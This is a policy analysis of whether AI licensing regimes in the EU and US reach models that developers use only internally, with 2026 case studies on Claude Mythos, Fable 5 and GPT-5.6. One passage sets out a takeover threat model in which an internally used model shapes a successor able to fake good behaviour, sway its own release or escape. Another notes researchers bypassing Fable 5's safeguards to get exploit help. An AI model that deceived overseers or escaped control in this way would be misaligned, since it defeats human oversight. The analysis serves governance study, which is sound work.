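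The act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with the interface, tools and permissions it needs to do anything. Article 2(1)(a) applies the act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose AI models, it mentions only placing on the market. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's published copy of the act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. The developer appears to do this when it gives its Dublin staff an agent built on the research model.

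Pistillo finds three further routes by which an internal system could come under the act:

- The act covers deployers located in the EU, and a deployer is simply an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.
- It covers systems used abroad if people use their output in the EU, for instance when Dublin staff work with results that the research model produced in California.
- "Placing on the market" could include supplying a system for use in the company's own business, because EU product law often reads commercial activity broadly.

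Covering the system would achieve little by itself. The act's heaviest duties on systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI research isn't on the list. The duties that matter here, such as evaluating the model, reducing systemic risk and protecting the model from theft, apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Anyone arguing for coverage therefore has to show that the act also covers the model inside the system.

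Recital 97 offers a way to apply the act to a model that is never released. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not rules themselves. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The research model needs tools, computing power and access to code to run experiments, so it would almost certainly be part of such a system. Pistillo finds this route more persuasive than a broad reading of "placing on the market". He adds that it would be odd for the act to cover specialised internal systems but not the general-purpose models that pose greater risks.

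The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines says a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The FAQ also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law.

The act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is hard to reconcile with an exemption for AI research, because it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and asks signatories to assess risk over a model's entire life, including before release. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the code applies only to models the act already covers, so it cannot settle which models those are. The code also lets signatories define their own risk tiers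 and decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### The case against

The plainest objection comes from the wording of Article 2, which uses both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for systems but only "placing on the market" for models. This suggests that lawmakers did not intend the law to reach a model just because it is used internally. Pistillo accepts that the two phrases would mean nearly the same thing if "placing on the market" included a company's use of its own model.

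Article 3(63) is a bigger obstacle to covering the research model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, and the research model is used only for those activities. Supporters of coverage can argue that building the model into a working system already counts as placing it on the market, so the exclusion no longer applies. But a court could equally apply the exclusion first and never consider the integration rule.

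Under an exception in Recital 97, the duties on models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product and do not affect people's rights. The developer could argue that the exception applies because no customer ever receives anything from the research model. But the successor is a product, and the research model wrote much of the code used to train it. The argument for coverage gets stronger as the model does more of the work, as it should under a rule about automated AI research. The same recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but doesn't specify whether this overrides the exception.

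There is also some tension in Pistillo's use of recitals. He rejects a generous reading of Recital 109, which seems to excuse anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, because a recital cannot override an article. An opponent could raise the same objection to the argument for coverage, which depends on Recital 97. The best reply is probably that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means, whereas the generous reading of Recital 109 would create an exemption wider than the one in Article 2. Judges would still have to decide when a recital goes beyond explaining an article.

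A developer might also avoid the dispute by keeping the research model and its results away from the Dublin office, since every route to applying the act requires some connection with the EU. Its European researchers would lose a valuable tool, but a regulator could not easily show that the act applied unless a court accepted that the successor, once on sale in Europe, was itself output of the research model.

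### How far the EU's research exemptions go

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This covers the work of building an internal research model, such as pretraining. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption ends when staff start using the model, because internal use is a way of putting a system into service. The developer might argue that using the model to build its successor is itself development activity. That may exempt the successor for now, but it gives no reason to exempt the model already in use.

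Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research. The act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for the boundary between the two in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. He draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

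By those tests, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would count as scientific, and so would most work on how models work internally. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented. The research model fails both tests, because the developer uses it on a very large scale to build something it will sell.

The analogy has limits, and Pistillo raises several of them himself. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as those at the particle physics laboratory CERN. A general discovery about learning may end up in a commercial model years later. The EU's data protection regulation also describes scientific research much more broadly, including applied and privately funded work. If a court used that description, much of a frontier developer's research might qualify as scientific.

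The company would still have to show that it developed the model specifically for research. A general-purpose model that managers later assigned to the research team would not meet this condition. But because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, the company could claim the exemption for a system built specifically for research, even if the model inside it is general-purpose.

Kwon and Casper think the act would cover most general-purpose models in internal operational use. They rely on Pistillo for much of the reasoning, so the two papers are not independent, and Pistillo calls the question open. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, goes further and treats the EU code as requiring reports on internal use, as the two state laws do.

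Lawmakers amended the European Union's AI Act in 2026 without settling whether it covers a model that is never released. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package of amendments, did not change the research exemptions or the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service. It did change who would handle a case. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility since 27 July for overseeing AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which describes most internal systems at frontier developers. The Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so the AI Office could now test the question in a real case.

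### The research model under all five regimes

| Regime | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover the research model? | Duty on internal use | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Arguable if Dublin staff use it, doubtful if they do not | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Fines |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Publish and follow a framework, report to the state | Civil penalties |
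| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, while New York staff use it | Nearly the same as California's | Civil penalties |
| Federal Risk Evaluation Act | Not law | Probably, for the duty to take part in testing | Take part, hand over materials on request | At least $1 million a day |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | No | None | None |

None of the five would make the developer wait for an official decision before using the research model. California's law most clearly covers the model, but it was not meant to create a licensing system.

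Someone drafting a licence could borrow the better wording from each. The EU's "own use" is a good basis for defining deployment, provided that the definition also covers use by other AI systems and the duty applies to the company wherever its staff are. The research exemption could cover studying a model but not using a model to improve another one. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does rather than what the company calls it, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. They acknowledge that regulators would find this hard to verify.

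Some cases would be difficult under any wording. Suppose a safety team uses the research model to study an older model and discovers a cheaper way to train. An exemption based on purpose would cover the study, and the developer could then use the discovery in its next commercial model. Lawmakers could end the exemption once the developer uses the results to train a more capable model. The developer could then do the research without approval, and officials could check its training logs for that use.

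## Judging a working example: US review before release in 2026

Congress has passed no AI licensing law, but in June 2026 the US government twice kept leading models from the public until officials were satisfied. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of one of its models at the government's request. The table lists the main steps from June to September and how much each limited the developer's own use of its models.

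| Date (2026) | Step | Legal basis | Limit on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early government access to models | Presidential authority, with no licensing statute | None |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department's export-control powers | No use by foreign staff |
| 26 June | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | None that OpenAI mentioned |
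| Early August | Officials finish the framework for early access | The June order | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None, only a pledge | Monitoring during training, with no wait |

### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 required officials to build a classified set of benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

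Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the two then choose those partners together. The same section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models.

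The order does not limit internal use, and the 30 days are counted back from the planned release. If the order had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, officials could have had access from 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff started using it, and staff could have kept using the model throughout the review. The 30 days would never begin for a model that its developer never plans to release.

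An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The longer review would have given testers more time, but unless the draft also limited internal use, it could have given developers two more months of exclusive use of their best models.

Another gap is that the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was much better at AI research but no better at hacking. The two skills probably improve together for now, since both rely on understanding code, but outsiders can't check where the threshold is set.

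Nguyen points out in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that even a well-chosen threshold is hard to apply. A model's capabilities change with further training and with the software around it, so one that looks unremarkable in an isolated test may become a potent cyber tool inside an automated system. A frontier developer can also give an internal model far more computing power and access to code than most testers can. Officials who test the model alone may therefore underestimate what it can do for its developer.

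### What the export controls stopped

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On the evening of 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which used its power to control exports of sensitive technology. The Brennan Center notes that the bureau acted before the testing process in the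 June order could have been ready.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

This was the only step in 2026 that clearly restricted internal use. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export, known as a deemed export, even if nothing leaves the country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns companies that this can include indirect use, such as a company system automatically sending a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. By that reasoning, Anthropic might have broken the order if one of its Canadian researchers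 had asked an AI agent for help and the agent had passed part of the job to Mythos 5.

The order didn't restrict American employees, though. Anthropic wrote that it was removing access "for all users", without saying whether that included its American staff. They may have stopped using the models, but the order as Anthropic described it would have let them keep using them, even to build a successor. Restricting access by nationality is also a poor way to limit automated AI research. A ban on foreign staff could badly disrupt a laboratory that employs many of them, but a small team of citizens could still supervise thousands of copies of a model.

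Any limit on internal use also came late. Anthropic, the US government and other testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the model existed for at least those weeks, and staff could have used it in research during that time.

Officials were worried about outside users. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and this blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

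The classifier made Fable 5 harder for customers to misuse but did not limit what Anthropic could do with the underlying model. A developer can keep a version without such safeguards for its own work, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Officials could reasonably approve the repaired product and still know little about how useful the model was for AI research.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

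Before launching its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, OpenAI showed the government its plans for them and what they could do. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

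No public order required OpenAI to wait. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but went along with it as the best route to wider access. As OpenAI described it, the request covered only outside users, so its own researchers could keep using GPT-5.6. The twelve days between the preview and the reported approval added little to whatever internal lead OpenAI already had. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by about 8% in twelve days.

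The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for early access. They reportedly finished it in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to its text.

The framework might contain a provision on internal use, but a binding limit on such use would be surprising because the order behind the framework concerns access before release. Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to know when to approach officials about a model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a reasonable compromise in which the detailed tests stay classified but the government publishes a screen based on computing power or capability. Developers could then tell in advance whether officials would want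 to review a model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
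- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord is better suited than the June order to capability gains inside a developer because its monitoring starts during training. A company that followed it should notice a capability jump in a checkpoint long before release. But the reports go to the company's own board, and nobody in government has to approve the next step, so a board that learns a model has become much better at AI research can let staff use it immediately.

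The accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. The accord's text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

### The bill that the Senate blocked

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, so one objection could block it. Ted Cruz objected, and Warner promised to keep pressing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

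The safety-testing requirement probably would not have covered internal use. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) describes it as applying before developers release new models. On that description, a developer that never released a model would have had nothing to submit.

A bill text that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July fits the same description. It defines a frontier model broadly, as one that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. An internal model could easily meet that definition, but the section deals with testing "prior to public release", so it can miss models that stay inside the company.

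The July text also fell short of a licence. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have had to hand over model weights and the software to run them, and that the NSA would have had 21 days to test them. Release would not have depended on the NSA finishing its tests, and the bill had no procedure for settling disagreements about the results. Developers would also have had to register a model before introducing it into commerce, wording that raises the same doubt as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill about whether purely internal research is covered.

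Another Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would create a duty of care for AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. That could be a bad trade for anyone worried about capability gains inside developers before release. If the government could block models only at release, and the override removed California's duties on internal use, Congress would create a release licence but give up one of the few existing laws that clearly cover unreleased models.

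### The case that this amounts to licensing

Several commentators concluded within weeks that the United States already had a licensing system. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Its main complaint was that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Three days later, Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) reached the same conclusion and took GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government was not just singling out Anthropic.

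The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case. It accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards apply to a model, who gets it early and when it can be released to the public. After the action against Anthropic, every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. Conner wrote both this analysis and the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent, but the Foundation for American Innovation and Lee reached similar conclusions separately.

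The weakness of this case is that it offers few examples. Officials used legal force once, against a model already on sale, and got one other company to delay a launch. Under the June order, a developer can apparently go ahead if officials have not finished within the 30 days. The Brennan Center also reads the order this way, but adds that a company doing so could face legal and financial retaliation. Since developers don't have to wait for an answer, the order created a voluntary review, while the export controls worked as a licence while they lasted. OpenAI's delay falls between the two, since the company chose to wait but had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

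### The legal basis

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing through the June order. The administration would have needed an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without either, courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to require permits.

This is consistent with the claim that a licensing system exists in practice, since a government can get developers to comply without the legal power to compel them. *Just Security* described how that might work even before the export controls. The June order doesn't specify how long the trusted-partner stage lasts, so a developer and the government could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. Large companies might welcome this if it strengthened their position against smaller rivals.

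The export controls have a stronger legal basis because Congress has given the executive branch power over exports. But that power is poorly suited to AI licensing. It stopped domestic sales of Fable 5 only because Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans. Under the order as Anthropic described it, a company able to verify users' nationality could keep selling to Americans.

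Export controls fit internal use worst. When American employees run a model on American servers for their own company, there is no obvious export. The government would need a different power to make them stop, and a request would be harder to enforce informally because the public couldn't see whether the company had complied. Officials can tell within minutes whether OpenAI has opened GPT-5.6 to everyone, but they can't easily tell whether its researchers have stopped using it.

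Both the Center for American Progress and Anthropic want Congress to legislate. The Center proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. Such a statute would have to respect constitutional limits, but it could solve the problem that *Just Security* identified. It would constrain capability gains inside developers only if the power also covered internal deployment.

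### Which of the four conditions the system met

The system largely failed the first condition, that the law apply to unreleased models. The export controls came closest. For 18 days they applied to internal use, but only to foreign staff's use of two named Anthropic products. The June order mentions models under development but doesn't require anyone to submit them. The accord covers training but is not law.

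The US review partly met the second condition, that the authority learn of the jump. Officials saw GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch. At the end of June, Anthropic also promised the government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to help with testing. But the government still depended on the developer to come forward, and Anthropic promised access before broad release rather than before internal use. Evaluators embedded in the company would have a better chance of seeing a jump when it happened.

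Neither case met the third condition, a decision before the developer has used the gain. Anthropic had already released its models when Commerce acted, and OpenAI already had a working GPT-5.6 when it agreed to the limited preview. Even with complete information, officials would have had no scheduled point at which to decide whether researchers could start using a new model.

The fourth condition is that companies must not benefit from avoiding the rule. The pressure worked well on companies that wanted to sell. Anthropic lost the use of its two newest products for more than two weeks, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch without receiving a legal order. But a company that had kept GPT-5.6 for its own research would have had no launch to delay. Without a new order against its foreign staff, it would have lost only the revenue it had already chosen to forgo.

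## Working out when a developer gains by not releasing

If a law requires a licence only at release, a developer can avoid official review by using its model only internally. It gives up the revenue from release, but it can still use the model to speed up its research, and it avoids outside testing and study by rivals.

A developer that sells a model can keep using it internally, though, so faster research is not in itself a reason to withhold it. The developer gains by withholding only if it avoids losses that release would cause. Serving customers takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments. Rivals can also use a released model in their own research or train on its outputs, which is known as distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls this help to rivals plausibly the biggest drawback of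 release.

### What a hold would have to earn

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer would make $1 billion a month in profit from releasing a model and expects a better model to replace it after six months. Holding it back for all six months costs $6 billion, so the developer gains only if having the model to itself is worth more than $6 billion. Only the extra value of exclusive use counts, because the developer could use the model internally either way.

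Now suppose the law requires a review before release but allows internal use during it. If the review takes L months and costs C billion dollars, including staff time and extra safeguards, a developer that applies for a licence will earn 6 − L − C billion dollars. The table shows how this changes the developer's choice.

| Length of review | Cost of review | Profit from applying | Private value needed per month of lost sales |
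|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 months | None | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 months | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 3 months | $2 billion | $1 billion | $0.33 billion |
| 5 months | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

A three-month review with no other cost halves both the profit from sales and the time left to sell, so private use still has to be worth $1 billion a month to beat selling. Charging for the review changes the comparison, because a developer that never applies avoids the cost. If the review costs $2 billion, private use needs to be worth only a third as much per month. In the last row, sales would only just cover the cost of the review, so even a small benefit from private use makes holding back more profitable. The same is true once the authority has refused a licence, because the developer then has no sales to lose.

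Real developers have other reasons to release. Customers who leave for a rival may not come back when the hold ends, and revenue pays for the chips that research needs. *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an alleged case of releasing too readily. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's own policy, and critics said OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards that level called for.

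### Safety, commercial advantage or avoiding regulation

A developer might withhold a model because release would be dangerous, because private use earns more, or because it wants to escape review. The public announcement could read the same in each case, so officials would need to look at the developer's conduct and at records from before the decision.

| Reason for withholding | What would end the hold | Evidence to look for |
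|---|---|---|
| Safety | A fix for a named danger | Test results that predate the decision, staff and money put into the fix |
| Commercial advantage | A rival catching up, or spare chips | Revenue forecasts, plans to move chips from customers to research |
| Avoiding regulation | A change in the rule | Legal advice about the trigger, release in places without the rule |

Heavy internal use of a withheld model is weaker evidence against the developer's safety explanation than it seems. If the developer fears that outsiders will misuse the model, it can sincerely withhold it while its own staff use it all day. But if it fears that the model will act against instructions, that danger exists inside the company too, so unrestricted internal use would cast doubt on the explanation.

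A developer's motives help in judging how strong its incentive to withhold a model is and how large a penalty would be needed to offset it. But they are a poor basis for the licence itself, because a model withheld for good reasons creates the same internal lead as one withheld for bad reasons.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, after at least six weeks of internal use, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model a developer had at first kept from the public altogether. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution, while Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

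The evidence for a safety motive is good. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic gave these abilities as its main reason for withholding the model, and noted that its own safety policy did not require it to do so. Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, reached a similar view on the day of the announcement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

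But a company can still use a model and earn money from it while withholding it from general release. Anthropic's staff used the model extensively in their daily work, including research. Once partners had used up their share of $100 million in free credits, they had to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

A wish to avoid regulation would explain very little here. No US authority could have blocked the release. California's transparency duties begin when a third party gets access, so the partner programme had probably triggered them already.

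Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that the public had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill. It proposes letting regulators pause a deployment, and considers it an advantage that they would intervene only when a developer wants to release a model broadly. Under that power alone, neither six weeks of internal use nor the partner programme would have led to a review. The article also suggests licensing large training runs, which would apply earlier.

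### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays at once in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and some news reports ran them together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes two of them:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause had no fixed end date.
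- It had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

The six weeks in CyberScoop's headline refers to a different decision, to delay pretraining of the next model from November until at least January.

Anthropic said what problem the release pause was meant to fix, which is consistent with a safety motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. The limit on internal use is stronger evidence, because a company withholding a model for private advantage would want its researchers to use it more.

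It is hard to tell how much Anthropic lost by pausing. Its existing models stayed on sale. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, possibly because investors approved of the caution or took it as a sign of very strong unreleased models. The pretraining delay may have slowed research only a little, because other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

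Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. Circumstances may have been partly responsible for the November pause. In June, officials had made Anthropic withdraw a product whose safeguards researchers had bypassed, so it had a business reason not to launch another one with weak classifiers.

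### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to train new ones at all. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

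The sources are anonymous, and the article does not say how long either company has held its models. But the article does show that people at both companies take the idea of permanent internal use seriously. If a company adopted that policy for safety reasons, its internal lead would never end. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

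Mills also describes a plan under which the strongest models would stay inside the companies, while outsiders got access through products for business, science and mathematics. The public has already seen results from such models. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. A developer that can sell a model's results without releasing the model gives up less revenue by withholding it. In the invented example, if such sales brought in $600 million a month, private use would need to be worth only another $400 million.

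No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has kept a model entirely internal to avoid regulation. This is only mildly reassuring, because until June 2026 the United States had nothing like a release licence to avoid, and a company with this motive would have little reason to admit it.

### The argument for releasing sooner

The AI Futures essay argues that delaying release can increase the worst risks. In its example, a company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it is able and inclined to. The takeover happens after release, but the successor's goals depend on the model that did the research, so a check at release comes too late. By then the successor may also be able to fake good behaviour, influence the decision about its own release, or escape. Much the same argument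 applies if a few people secretly control the successor's goals.

Delay also widens the gap between internal and public models. If time horizons double every 110 days, as METR estimates, and a company's public models are four months behind its internal ones, the internal models' horizons are about 2.1 times as long. According to the essay, a wide gap concentrates power and gives society less chance to understand what is coming. It also keeps outside safety researchers from using the best tools and studying the best models.

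The essay therefore tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. By late June, four months after staff began using Mythos Preview, the author thought Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training.

The main reply is that release spreads the risk of misuse, because attackers get the model at the same time as defenders. Mythos Preview is an awkward case for the essay because maintainers of the affected software needed time to fix it. The essay accepts that delay reduces misuse in the near term. It describes the effect as unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful after that, because defenders learn from gradual releases and would be unprepared for a sudden large one. It also discusses permanently giving defenders better models than the public, but says this would be expensive and hard to sustain.

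Much of this disagreement depends on the length of the delay. A few weeks of partner-only access has a clear benefit, because partners can fix the worst flaws first. The benefit shrinks as they fix them, while the gap remains. Unauthorised users may also get in despite the restrictions. *Just Security* mentions reports from April that some had got into Mythos.

The essay's case has its own weakness, because releasing today's model does not slow development of the next one, and the revenue might even help pay for it. Earlier release could give the public models closer to the frontier but also make the frontier advance faster.

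### Equal duties for internal use

The most direct remedy is to require a review before internal use as well as before release. In the invented example, a developer that never released its model would then have to wait the same L months and pay the same C billion. It could no longer avoid either by withholding the model, so private use would again have to be worth $1 billion a month to beat selling.

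The two reviews can cover different things. Officials would look at protection against theft, monitoring, and what the model may do in research before internal use, and at misuse by outsiders before release. Any work required only for release still makes withholding slightly more attractive, so it makes sense to do the expensive capability tests before internal use and reuse the results. The law would also have to let the developer run the model for those tests.

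Amodei's proposals for legislation would partly achieve this. As Lifland quotes them, companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block internal use as well as release. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions but prefers this to letting companies judge their own risks. Maheshwari and colleagues ask only for a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model internally. Such a report would inform officials without making the developer wait.

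Equal duties burden ordinary research and work only if officials find out that the model exists. But they remove the reward for withholding it, which neither of the other two remedies fully does.

### Counting partner access as release

A narrower rule would treat access by selected partners as release. Under that rule, Mythos Preview would have needed a licence before partners got access on 7 April, whereas a rule about broad availability would never have applied to it. Covering partner access would stop a developer from earning money from dozens of large customers without review. Lawmakers could extend the rule to products that pass customers' requests to an unreleased model. A published proof or a new drug produced with the model would be harder to cover, because the customer never uses the model.

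A review would also have delayed the repair of critical software. A short provisional approval for defensive work, with a cap on the number of partners, would reduce that delay. The rule would still not cover the first six weeks of internal use.

### Limiting the internal lead

Lawmakers could also set a maximum time between a model's first internal use and its general release. To keep public models within a factor of 1.5 of internal ones on METR's current trend, the limit would have to be 64 days. That limit would have run out on 29 April for Mythos Preview.

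An unconditional duty to release would be dangerous because it would force developers to release models before their safeguards were ready. Developers would need the option to stop using the model internally instead, except for safety work. Anthropic's restriction on one of its models in November suggests that a company can do this, at least when it is worried about the model itself. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further for models that are nearly able to automate AI research, proposing that companies release them before using them for that research at all.

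Partner access should not count as release for this purpose, even if it triggers the licence. According to the essay, access for a small group of partners provides few of the benefits of a public release, and if it counted, a developer could meet any deadline by giving one friendly company an account.

Developers could also get round the limit by releasing a much weaker version of the model, or by describing the first weeks of internal use as testing. The law would therefore have to define which version counts and start the clock when the model first does useful work for the company. Official delay could also make the limit impossible to meet, since a developer can't release within 64 days if a review takes 90. Pausing the clock during the review would let the gap grow again, so either the authority would have to decide faster or the developer would have to stop using the model until the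 authority decides.

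## Choosing what triggers the licence

Requiring approval for internal use as well as release removes the incentive to withhold a model, but lawmakers still have to decide what triggers the requirement. The six main candidates are release, training compute, pretraining loss, measured capability, the start of internal use, and characteristics of the company.

A hypothetical model shows how the triggers differ. Its developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and plans never to release the model. The developer pretrains the model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then improves it by reinforcement learning for 90 days. The authority has already approved an older model that predicted text equally well after pretraining. Capability here means a score on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

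| Day | Event | Operations so far | Score against the approved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pretraining ends | 6 × 10^25 | 10 points lower |
| 30 | Staff start using a checkpoint for AI research | 6.5 × 10^25 | Equal |
| 90 | Reinforcement learning ends | 7.5 × 10^25 | 20 points higher |

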